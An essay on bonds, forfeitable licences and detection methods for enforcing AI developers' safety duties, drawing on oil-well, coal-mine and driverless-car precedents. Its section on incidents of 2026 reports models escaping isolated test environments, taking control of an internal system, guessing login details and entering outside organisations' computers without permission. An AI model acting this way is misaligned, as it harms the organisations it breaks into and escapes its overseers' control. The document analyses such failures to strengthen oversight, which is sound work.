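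When an oil or gas well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that it doesn't contaminate groundwater. If the owner disappears without plugging it, the well becomes an orphan well and the state has to pay for the plugging. Texas began to require bonds in 1991, but firms with a good record could pay $100 a year instead, and most did. In 2001 the legislature required bonds from every firm. A firm could post $2 for each foot of well depth, or a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 99, or $250,000 for more. A firm with five wells could get a $25,000 bond for perhaps $500 a year if a surety trusted it, or $3,750 a year if the surety charged 15%.

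Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by using the way Texas phased it in. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual operating licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Firms couldn't change their renewal month, which depended on when they had first registered. Firms that renewed shortly before March 2002 should therefore have been much like those that renewed shortly after, except that they didn't yet need a bond.

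The requirement caused an extra 5% to 7% of firms to leave the industry, nearly all of them small. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives estimated exit rates for firms that were already producing before 1997:

| Firms by output | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
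| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The firms that left tended to be the ones a regulator would want to leave. In the 2015 version of the study, they had 42% more environmental violations per well than the firms that stayed. About 22% of the firms that left faced plugging costs of more than twice their yearly revenue, compared with 9.5% of those that stayed. Other operators took over most of the departing firms' leases, so much of the production continued. Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded.

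Environmental results improved too. Firms leaving the industry had together been abandoning about 16 wells a month, and this fell to about three. The number of orphan wells per lease those firms had operated fell by 65%. Violations of the water protection rules fell by 25%, and blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69%.

These environmental estimates are less certain than the effect on exits, because they mostly compare the years before and after the rule, when other things may also have changed. The fall in orphan wells is the most convincing, because it came just as bonded firms began to leave the industry and remained when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The fall in violations is also fairly convincing because, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) points out, violations fell noticeably among small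 drillers but not among large ones, which had little trouble getting a bond.

The bond probably doesn't explain the whole fall in blowouts, which Boomhower estimated at 51% after allowing for changes in Louisiana. Before the rule, the small firms that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas had about 40% of its blowouts, so the total would have fallen by only about 40% even if they had stopped having any. Larger firms must have improved as well, although the bond barely affected them.

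It was easier to make bonds work in Texas than it would be in AI regulation. An unplugged well stays where an inspector can find it, so detection is almost certain and a bond roughly equal to the cost of plugging is enough. A falsified safety test is far easier to hide, so the bond would have to be many times what the developer saved. Texas also gained a lot from driving out firms that couldn't pay for their own damage. AI regulation would gain less from this if the main developers are already rich.

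### Bonds that fell behind the cost

At the time of its reform, Texas estimated that plugging a well cost about $2 a foot, the same as the bond. The bond is still $2 a foot, but Oil & Gas Watch reports that the average cost had reached about $16 a foot by 2024. At those rates, a firm that abandons a 3,300-foot well forfeits $6,600 and avoids a bill of $52,800. Blanket bonds can be even weaker, since an operator with 1,000 wells needs to post only $250,000, or $250 a well.

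Texas's bill for plugging and cleaning up orphan wells has risen to a record $202 million, according to *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026). In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho compared bonds with the average cost of plugging orphan wells in 13 states and found the bonds too small to cover it in 11.

Owners can also sell a well before they have to pay for the clean-up, as taxi owners can sell a medallion before a penalty. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. Wells that change hands go on producing similar amounts but are less likely to get plugged. Some buyers may run old wells at lower cost, but the pattern also fits sellers passing their duties to firms that can't pay. A regulator can discourage this by keeping the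 seller's bond until the buyer has posted one large enough to cover the whole clean-up.

After decades of neglect, the federal government raised its minimum oil and gas bonds to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) cites an estimate that federal and tribal land had at least 15,913 known orphan wells by the end of 2021. In June 2026 the Interior Department proposed cutting the statewide minimum to $25,000 to encourage drilling, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Administration to Slash Oil-Drilling Bond Amount by 95%*. Taxpayers for Common Sense puts the average cost of dealing with an orphan well at $71,000, so a $500,000 bond pays for about seven wells and a $25,000 bond for about a third of one.

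A legislature that sets an AI bond as a fixed sum is likely to run into the same problem, and probably sooner, because the profit from releasing a model a few weeks early could easily double in a year. It would be safer to tie the bond to the developer's revenue, or to have the regulator recalculate it before each major release.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Some coal companies used self-bonds, in which a company guarantees the clean-up cost on the strength of its own finances, without finding a surety or setting aside any money. US federal law allows this in some cases, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

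A self-bond, which is a company's own promise to pay, adds almost nothing to what the company stands to lose. Suppose a company owes $500 million of restoration work. While it is solvent, the state can make it pay with or without a self-bond. If it goes bankrupt and its creditors recover 10% of what they are owed, the self-bond may be worth only $50 million.

This weakness became obvious when the three largest American coal companies, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. Together they had pledged $2.3 billion in self-bonds, according to West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *GAO Says Get Rid of Self Bonding*. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* put the national total at $3.86 billion, of which bankrupt companies owed $2.4 billion, or 62%. Regulators had accepted the companies' promises when coal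 was profitable, and the companies were least able to provide better security by the time regulators needed it.

The companies went on mining while they reorganised their debts, so the public did not immediately have to pay for the clean-up. The industry then moved away from self-bonds. By 2017 they made up about 12% of coal clean-up guarantees, or $1.2 billion, while sureties backed 76%, or $8 billion, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute. IEEFA also notes the GAO's doubts about whether the sureties could pay if the industry declined sharply. A surety can cope with one bankrupt client much more easily than ten at once. Sureties for AI developers would have the same problem if a fall in AI spending hurt all their clients together.

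The GAO recommended ending self-bonding. Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’* also describes a report in which a group representing western landowners argued that the remaining self-bonders had good credit and could afford a surety. If so, a ban would cost them little. Companies that can't find a surety are the ones whose own guarantees are least reliable. An AI regulator should be equally wary of a developer that offers its own valuation as security, since bad news about its models could destroy the valuation just when the regulator needs the money.

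### A bond for the worst case

*A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed a much larger kind of bond. Anyone starting an activity with uncertain environmental effects would post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the greatest damage it might do. The money would earn interest, and they would get it back, with some of the interest, as they showed that the worst outcome had not happened or would be less serious than feared. If damage occurred, the authorities would use the money to repair it and compensate the victims.

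This scheme shifts the burden of proof from the state, which has to prove harm to impose an ordinary fine, to the company, which has to prove safety to get its money back. That gives the company a reason to pay for research into the risks. A developer might, for example, recover part of its bond by showing that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. It would also have a reason to fund research that reached convenient conclusions, so the regulator would need its own experts.

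*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1993) argues that three problems restrict the use of environmental bonds: moral hazard, companies' shortage of cash, and legal limits on what contracts can require. Moral hazard includes the regulator's temptation to claim a bond the company doesn't deserve to lose. The paper concludes that bonds work best when people understand the possible damage well, breaches are easy to detect, few parties are involved, the bond is fairly small, the duty ends at a fixed time and the effects are reversible.

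Mine restoration meets most of these conditions. Frontier AI meets the one about few parties but hardly any of the others. Nobody can calculate the worst damage a future model might do, and some of it would be irreversible. A bond fits a narrower duty better, such as letting an auditor in by a given date, because compliance would be clear and a regulator could return the money soon afterwards.

### California's bond for driverless cars

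California's vehicle code already requires companies testing driverless cars to provide $5 million in financial security through insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Surety Bond* section, a bond must come from a surety authorised to do business in the state.

California approved a broad revision of its driverless-car rules in April 2026. Inside Global Tech reports that companies must still show that they can pay court judgments, by the same three methods. They must now also submit a safety case, a document explaining how the car works and why it is safe.

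The $5 million pays people who win damages for injury, death or damaged property, so a company that lies to the regulator without hurting anyone doesn't lose it. The amount is also tiny for a large company like General Motors, which spent about 2,000 times as much on Cruise. Self-insurance has the same weakness as self-bonding, though a company the size of General Motors could easily pay $5 million.

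### AI bonds in which investors lose the money

Two recent proposals for AI use "bond" in a different sense. In both, outside investors put up money that pays for harm caused by an AI system.

With an AI risk bond, the developer would write down in advance which bad outcome the bond covers. The outcome would have to come from "rogue behaviour", meaning that the system departs from its stated objectives or safety policies and causes harm or seriously misleads people. Investors would buy the bond, and an independent agent would hold their money. If the outcome occurred, some or all of the money would go to the victims. Otherwise, the investors would get it back with interest. Independent auditors would assess how well the developer manages its risks. Investors would demand more interest if they thought the risk was high or the terms were vague.

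The proposal includes a model of the price. Let *P* be the chance, as investors see it, that the bad outcome occurs and they lose everything. Let *r* be what they would get back from each dollar in a safe investment, and *R* what they get back from the risky bond if all goes well. Let *a* measure how much they dislike risk. They are willing to buy the bond when

(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*aR*)) = 1 − e^(−*ar*).

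The left side is the satisfaction they expect from the bond, and the right side is what they get from the safe investment. If *P* is too high, no return is enough to sell the bond.

The chance *P* depends on the system's expected impact *μ*, the uncertainty *s* around it, and the level of harm *τ* at which investors lose their money:

*P* = 1/(1 + e^((*μ* − *τ*)/*s*)).

A safer system has a higher *μ*, which lowers *P*. More disclosure lowers *s*, which also lowers *P* as long as investors expect a result better than the trigger level.

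Suppose the safe investment pays 4% a year and *a* is 1. If investors think the chance of losing their money is 2%, they require a return of about 7.8%. If the developer convinces them that the chance is 1%, they accept about 5.9%. On a $500 million bond, this saves the developer just under $10 million a year. The prospect of losing that saving would hardly deter the developer in the earlier example, which could gain $200 million by skipping a test. The developer would also get the saving if it skipped the test and persuaded investors that it hadn't.

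The model accounts for the rate investors charge but not for the developer's decision about how careful to be. Once investors have bought a bond at a fixed rate, the developer gains nothing on that bond from further precautions, which could lower its rate only on bonds it sells later.

AI Frontiers proposes AI catastrophe bonds to deal with this. The developer's payments to investors would include a surcharge that rises or falls with an independent index of its safety practices. A separate company would hold the investors' money and release it after a catastrophe. The trigger could be a court award, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources, or total losses across the industry.

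AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top for taking the risk. Developers would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the invested money each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Doubling a developer's payment for bad safety practices would take only another $10 million a year from it, and the index would first have to detect those practices.

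The table compares what a developer would lose if a $100 million bond of each kind paid out:

| Arrangement | Developer's immediate loss | Pressure on the developer beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Cash performance bond | $100 million | Fear of losing its own money |
| Surety bond, rich developer | $100 million, through repayment | Fear of having to repay, and the surety's fee |
| Surety bond, bankrupt developer | Little | The surety's fee |
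| AI risk bond | Nothing from the bond | The interest investors demand |
| AI catastrophe bond | Nothing from the bond | The interest, with a surcharge for poor safety |

A developer might become less careful after selling a catastrophe bond, because investors would pay for damage the developer might otherwise have to cover. Regulators could reduce this problem by making developers buy part of their own bonds. A developer that held a fifth of a $500 million bond would lose $100 million if the bond paid out. These bonds may still help compensate victims, since the money would be available even if the developer went bankrupt.

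### Harm that nobody could pay for

An article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, raises the more basic objection that bonds, insurance and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for harm after it happens, which isn't true of a catastrophe that threatens humanity. It therefore urges Congress to require licences, require independent testing before release, and provide legal power to stop a dangerous activity. It still calls for insurance and compensation funds as part of the licence.

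The objection is right about bonds that pay out only after harm. If an engineered disease kills a billion people, a $5 billion fund is almost irrelevant. The prospect of losing $5 billion would also do little to deter managers who weren't already deterred by the prospect of a billion deaths.

But if the company loses a performance bond for breaking a rule, the bond only has to be large enough to make the breach unprofitable. The $2 billion stake in the earlier weapons-test example is enough even if the weapon could do $2 trillion of damage. The company can lose the money while the model is still in the laboratory. A breach bond therefore supplements testing and licensing rules by giving the company a reason to obey them when nobody is looking.

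A performance bond may not prevent a catastrophe even when the developer follows the rules. A developer could run every required test honestly and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. It would rightly keep its bond even if that ability caused a disaster.

Deterrence also fails sometimes, and one failure may be too many. If bonds lead 95% of well owners to plug their wells, the state can plug the rest, but if the same share of AI developers protect a model that could cause a pandemic, the remaining 5% could still cause one. A regulator therefore needs the power to stop a dangerous model as well as to take money.

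Some gains may also be too large for any bond to offset. Suppose a developer believes it would earn $1 trillion by being first to build a system that can do most human work. Even if breaking the rules carried a 50% chance of punishment, the bond needed to deter it would be $2 trillion, about what Anthropic was reportedly worth when it was preparing to sell shares. A bond can deter ordinary corner-cutting, but probably not a company that believes it is about to be first to build such a system.

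### What it costs to tie up $1 billion

A company that posts a cash bond gives up the return it could have earned on the money elsewhere, minus any interest the bond earns. Suppose a large developer can raise money at 9% a year and a small one at 25%, and the bond earns 4% (invented figures). A $1 billion bond then costs the large developer $50 million a year and the small one $210 million.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
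|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $46 billion | $500 million |
| Yearly cost of a $1 billion cash bond | $50 million | $210 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 42% |
| Yearly fee if a surety provides the bond instead | $10 million (1%) | $150 million (15%) |

The large developer's revenue in this example is about four times what Anthropic earned in a recent quarter, so the cash bond would cost it less than half a day's sales. The small developer just reaches the revenue threshold for the main duties under New York's and California's laws, and the same bond would probably put it out of business. The surety fees are based on the rates Texas oil companies paid. A surety might also ask the small developer for $1 billion in collateral, and the developer would then have to find the cash anyway and pay the fee as well.

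A surety might also refuse to sell a bond at all. M&K Oil, a family business in Wyoming, tried several times to buy one and couldn't, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule Some Say Tries To Price Out Oil* (2025). It had to post the full amount in cash, which left less money for running its wells. The company said it didn't know why sureties had lost interest. A careful firm can therefore be refused a bond for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

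In Texas, the loss of small producers did little harm, because larger firms with better records took over most of the production and oil from one firm is much like oil from another. Losing small AI developers could do more harm if they would have brought new ideas or lower prices. A regulator could reduce the damage by matching the bond to the gain from a breach. If a small developer would gain only $20 million by skipping a test, and its chance of punishment is 10%, a $200 million bond is enough. That would cost it $42 million a year, still 8% of its revenue. If the regulator caught more violations and raised the chance of punishment to 50%, a $40 million bond would be enough and would cost the developer about $8 million a year.

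## How violations by AI developers come to light

The stake needed to deter an AI developer depends on the chance of catching it, which was assumed to be about 10% in most of the examples so far. A taxi regulator could measure that chance. Suppose New York sends inspectors posing as tourists on 200 rides, at $60 a ride including their time (an invented figure). For $12,000, the city learns roughly how many drivers overcharge. If none of the 200 drivers overcharges, the true rate is very probably below 2%, because at that rate 200 honest rides in a row would happen only about 2% of the time.

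A regulator has few occasions to check a frontier developer. If a developer releases four major models a year and cheats on each independently with a probability of one half, it will still go one year in sixteen without cheating. A clean year is therefore fairly weak evidence that a developer usually complies, even if the regulator examines every release perfectly.

Each check is also much harder:

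| | Taxi driver who overcharges | Developer that skips a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Who is present | The passenger | A few employees |
| Who else might notice | An inspector posing as a passenger | Usually nobody outside the company |
| What the regulator must establish | The route and the fare | What the test should have covered, and whether staff really ran it |
| Expertise needed | A map and a list of fares | Specialists in AI and, for a weapons test, in biology |
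| How often the occasion arises | Thousands of trips a year for each cab | A few releases a year |
| When the harm appears | At once | Perhaps years later, or never |

Weak security at an AI company is harder to detect than a cab refusing passengers at a taxi rank, which rival drivers can also report. It may leave no trace until a thief uses what he stole, and the company may not notice even then. Undisclosed internal deployment, in which a developer's staff use a powerful model that nobody outside knows about, is even harder to detect. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal use, among the five major challenges for a system of government approval. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers store and share AI models. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that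 it never meant to release and that only a small number of its staff used.

### Which duties a stake could rest on

Some safety duties are much easier to check than others. The table ranks them from the cheapest breach to prove to the most expensive.

| Duty | How a regulator could prove a breach | Could a stake rest on it? |
|---|---|---|
| File a document or report on time | Check the date | Yes, usually a small part of the stake |
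| Report the true result of a repeatable test | Run the test again on the same model | Yes, if the gap is too large to be chance |
| Maintain specified security measures | Inspect the systems and try to break in | Yes, for a named measure that is missing |
| Follow the rules inside training runs | Compare logs, hardware records and what staff say | Only if the company can't alter the records |
| Have "adequate safeguards" | Ask experts, who may disagree | No, unless the law spells out what is adequate |

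A missing safety framework is very easy to prove. A missing incident report is harder, because the regulator must first learn that an incident happened and then find out when the company knew of it. Proving that a report filed on time contains a false statement is as hard as establishing the facts it misstates.

Repeatable tests are the most promising basis for a large stake. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of 1,000 dangerous requests. If the regulator repeats the test and gets 97%, the difference may well be chance. If it gets 70%, the developer's figure was wrong or the two sides ran the test differently. The rules should therefore fix the method in advance and make the developer keep the exact version of the model it tested. Otherwise the developer can blame the regulator's testers or say it has since replaced the model.

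Repeating a test doesn't show whether the developer ran it the first time. A developer that invents a 98% score will pass the check if its model does score 98% when retested. A developer that is confident in its model may therefore skip the test, and sometimes it will be wrong about the model. Time-stamped logs of the original test would help, as long as the developer can't fabricate them afterwards.

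An inspector can check security measures such as who has access to the model's weights, but a system that passes inspection may still be insecure. OpenAI ran the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion in an environment it had designed to be isolated, but its models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. An inspection a month earlier might have found every required measure in place. It would be reasonable to take part of a developer's stake if a required control was missing, but much harder to justify taking it for an unknown flaw in somebody else's software.

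Almost all the evidence of what happens inside training runs is on the company's own computers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's review of its past training and testing spanned "billions" of runs. No team of inspectors could read the records of that many runs, so a regulator would have to search them with software, probably including AI models. The regulator could also require developers to send a copy of their logs to an independent custodian every day, so that a missing log would itself be a breach, as easy to prove as a missing report.

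A duty to have "adequate safeguards" is the worst basis for making a company forfeit its licence or bond. Experts can disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is adequate, so a regulator would often penalise a company that had acted reasonably. This is unfair and weakens deterrence. It is better to require specific measures, such as passing a named test with a set pass mark, and to use suspension when a model passes every test but still looks dangerous.

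The easiest duties to enforce aren't necessarily the most important. If regulators take bonds or revoke licences only when documents are late, developers will file on time but may change nothing else.

### Who found the incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from three leading developers got into outside computer systems without permission during training or testing. These cases give some idea of who finds problems and how long it takes. None of them breached a forfeitable licence, because the developers didn't hold one, and nobody has shown that the companies intended the intrusions.

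| Incident | Event | Found by the developer | Affected organisation told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September |
| Misconfigured evaluations (Anthropic) | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
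| Outside systems entered during a test (Google's Gemini) | May | – | – | By 6 October |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack first. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack with its models on 20 July, after a monitoring alert led it to a separate problem on its own network. The two companies then compared their findings. OpenAI might have discovered its role without Hugging Face's announcement, but the match between the two companies' findings made that role much easier to confirm.

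Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings before the intrusion and failed to act on others. In late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team noticed models communicating in unexpected ways and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that its models had taken control of an internal system. The company took the system offline, made repairs, and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July problem did not realise how important the models' communications were.

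So the company had much of the evidence but didn't put it together. This would make it hard to decide when the company "knew", which matters if a reporting deadline runs from then.

The Australian case took much longer to emerge. A model that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into non-public parts of a government website that publishes Medicare statistics. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the access and for how it handled the incident. The company found the incident only because the Hugging Face case had prompted it to review earlier activity, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The review found activity affecting four Australian agencies, though some of it involved only public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

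OpenAI recorded the event internally about 54 days after it happened and emailed the agency 29 days after that. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident. By that standard the email was two weeks late, although this incident might not have been serious enough for the law to cover it. OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox for security tips, where Information Age reports that staff read it about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute on 19 September, nine days after the email. A regulator that depends on incident reports needs a staffed address to receive them and people who can judge how serious they are.

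Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models were supposed to work inside isolated test environments. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found three intrusions into real organisations by the next day. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest to April, so it went undiscovered for at least 85 days. Since the search took only about a day, Anthropic could apparently have found that intrusion much sooner.

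The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare site, also seems not to have known of the intrusion before OpenAI's email. Of these four victims, only Hugging Face, a technology company, is known to have detected the intrusion itself.

Less is known about the Gemini case. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, says that the model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* adds that the model guessed login details. Neither gives the date Google found out. The Ukrainian report describes the incident as the first known case of its kind, but one of Anthropic's had happened in April, so the order in which such cases become public is a poor guide to the order in which they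 happened.

More violations may come to light. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its models' testing back to November 2025.

Detection seems to be improving. OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that new monitoring had let it alert the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar intrusions into Australian government sites.

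The table leaves out every case that nobody found, so these delays cannot be used to calculate a probability of detection. They are also probably too optimistic a guide to how a skipped safety test would come to light, because a skipped test, unlike an intrusion, has no victim and leaves no records on somebody else's computers.

Research on company accounts suggests a way for a regulator to estimate how many violations it misses. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, and their books came under unusually close scrutiny. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared the frauds found at those companies with the frauds found elsewhere, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. An AI regulator could similarly choose a few releases at random, have a second,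 much larger team inspect them, and check how much the first team missed. The estimate would be rough with only a handful of developers, but better than a guess.

### Audits and embedded evaluators

In a periodic audit, outsiders visit the company to check records, interview staff and repeat some tests. This works well for documents, test results and security measures. But the auditors see mainly what the company shows them, and the company knows roughly when they are coming.

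The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page outside review of the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period covers the attack itself but excludes the sighting in late May, the alert in June and the decision to resume testing after the problem on 5 July. Those events would matter most to a regulator asking whether OpenAI had been careless, so an auditor working for a regulator would need the power to choose which dates to review.

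An embedded evaluator works inside the company full time and could hear about an internal model before it causes trouble, notice that a six-week test has finished in four days, or ask why staff chose to continue a run after an alert. One guide to staffing is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant and supports them with visiting specialists.

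AI developers would probably need more than two evaluators each, because the work changes quickly and covers several fields. Ten evaluators at each of five developers, at $500,000 per person, would cost $25 million a year (invented figures). This is a lot per inspector compared with taxi inspection, but very little compared with the developers' revenue. It may be harder to find 50 people who understand the work, don't own shares in a developer and aren't hoping to be hired by one. Evaluators who spend years in the same office may also come to see things as the developer does, so a regulator should move them from time to time.

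### Whistleblowers

Employees are the only people certain to be present when a company falsifies a test. *Certified Safe* recommends that the federal government strengthen protection for whistleblowers in the AI industry. This protection costs the regulator very little until someone comes forward, and an employee who does can tell the regulator which records to read out of a very large number.

Financial rewards also seem to encourage people to report violations. Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of what it recovers, which is particularly relevant to health care because the government pays for so much of it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the corporate frauds it studied in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways,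 so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The US securities regulator also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

A large forfeitable stake can pay for a generous whistleblower reward, since 1% of a $2 billion stake is $20 million. Without a reward, a larger stake could make employees less likely to report breaches, because employees of AI companies often own shares. If revocation would cut the share price by 30%, an engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $1.5 million by reporting a breach that led to it, and might also lose her job and her friends. Legal protection against dismissal doesn't cover the loss on her shares.

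### Incident reports and hardware records

The regulator learns from incident reports about events that the company has already found, and the 2026 cases suggest that developers find many of them before anybody else does. Reports also let one company's discovery prompt others to search, as OpenAI's did at Anthropic. They don't help when the company hasn't looked, and they help little when it deliberately broke a rule and hopes not to be caught.

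Hardware records could provide evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would securely record how much computing a training run used, which chips were connected to each other, and where they were. Such chips might eventually also verify what data and training techniques a developer used, and let outside auditors test a model without access to its weights.

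These records would be most useful for detecting undisclosed training runs, because they could show that a developer's chips were busy with two large runs when it reported only one. They might also expose an invented test. If a company claims to have spent six weeks testing a model and the records show only a few hours of computing, the test was either tiny or didn't happen. But the records can't show whether the testers asked the right questions.

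Relatively few devices would need the monitoring feature. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that advanced data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. The technology isn't ready, because engineers still have to make the chips resist tampering by well-funded attackers, protect trade secrets, and work with the many different ways developers connect their hardware. New chips also take a long time to design and install, so a regulator that wants to start soon will need people to do the monitoring.

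| Method | What it adds | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audit | Checks of documents, test results and security | Anything that happens between visits or outside the agreed scope |
| Embedded evaluator | Early knowledge of internal models and decisions | Things staff keep from the evaluator |
| Whistleblower | Evidence of deliberate deception | Problems that employees don't recognise or are afraid to report |
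| Incident report | Events the company has found | Events it hasn't found or chooses to hide |
| Hardware record | The size, place and time of computing | The quality and honesty of a test |

### How much a better audit saves

Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by skipping a safety test. The regulator has a 20% chance of uncovering the violation, a 50% chance of then proving it, and a 50% chance of taking the stake if it does. The developer therefore has a 5% chance of losing the stake, which must be $4 billion for the expected loss to equal the gain.

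A new audit then raises the chance of uncovering the violation to 50% and, by producing better evidence, raises the chance of proving it to 80%. The detection probability is now 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%, so the required stake falls by three quarters to $1 billion. If the developer posts the stake as a cash bond at a net cost of 5% a year, it saves $150 million a year. If the audit cost $20 million a year, the saving would be more than seven times its cost. A small developer whose cash costs it 21% a year would save $630 million a year.

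The audit helps even more if the regulator sometimes takes the stake of an innocent company. If the chance of that is 2%, the audit reduces the required stake from $6.7 billion to $1.1 billion, provided that it doesn't add errors. If the auditors are overconfident and raise the chance of a wrongful forfeiture to 8%, the required stake falls only to $1.7 billion, and innocent companies lose their stakes four times as often.

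Even a perfect audit can't raise the detection probability above 50% in this example, because the regulator takes the stake in only half of the cases it proves.

### Why a company might stop looking

A large stake can also lower the chance of detection. Suppose a developer finds that one of its models broke into somebody else's computers three months ago because staff had left out a required safeguard. If the developer reports this, it has a 50% chance of losing its $2 billion licence. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the regulator will find out and revoke the licence. The expected cost is $1 billion for reporting and $200 million for staying silent, so a company that cares only about money will stay silent.

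A company may prefer not to look for incidents that it would have to report. Suppose a review of old records costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of finding one. The review would cost the company $205 million on average, with $5 million for the review itself and $200 million in expected losses from the risk to its licence. Without the review, the expected loss is $40 million (a 20% chance that there is an incident, times a 10% chance that it leads to a $2 billion loss), and deleting the records would reduce it further.

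Much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from reviews that the developers chose to carry out. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated and published their findings despite the risk to their reputations and the chance of losing customers, but neither had a multibillion-dollar licence that it could lose over a single finding. A harsh forfeiture rule in early 2026 would quite possibly have discouraged these reviews and left the Medicare intrusion and Anthropic's three cases undiscovered.

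A reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives companies slightly more reason not to look for violations, because a company that discovers nothing cannot miss the deadline. The regulator could respond by requiring developers to keep their records for two years, search them every month by an agreed method, and file the results. A company that stopped searching would then be breaking a rule that is easy to check, although companies could still search badly.

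### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

The usual way to encourage companies to report their own violations is to charge them less if they do so promptly. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that this need not weaken deterrence. If silence has an expected cost of $200 million, as above, the regulator can offer to settle for $190 million in return for a confession. Confessing saves the company $10 million in expectation, and the violation still costs it almost as much as before. The regulator also saves the expense of an investigation.

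That discount is enough to make a company report what it already knows it did, but not to make it search for accidents. In the example above, a review might cost $5 million and have a 20% chance of finding an incident. If the company had to pay $190 million for whatever it found, looking would cost it $43 million on average, more than the $40 million it expects to lose by not looking. The review is worthwhile only if the penalty is below $175 million, or below $100 million if the chance of finding anything is only 5%.

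A regulator could therefore treat accidents and deliberate violations differently. A company that finds an accident through its own review and reports it within days might pay little or nothing beyond the cost of repairing the damage. A company that confesses to faking a test should pay close to the full expected penalty, and at least what it gained. Otherwise it could profit by cheating and then confessing in exchange for a reduced penalty.

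Under its audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the waiver doesn't cover repeat violations or those that cause serious harm.

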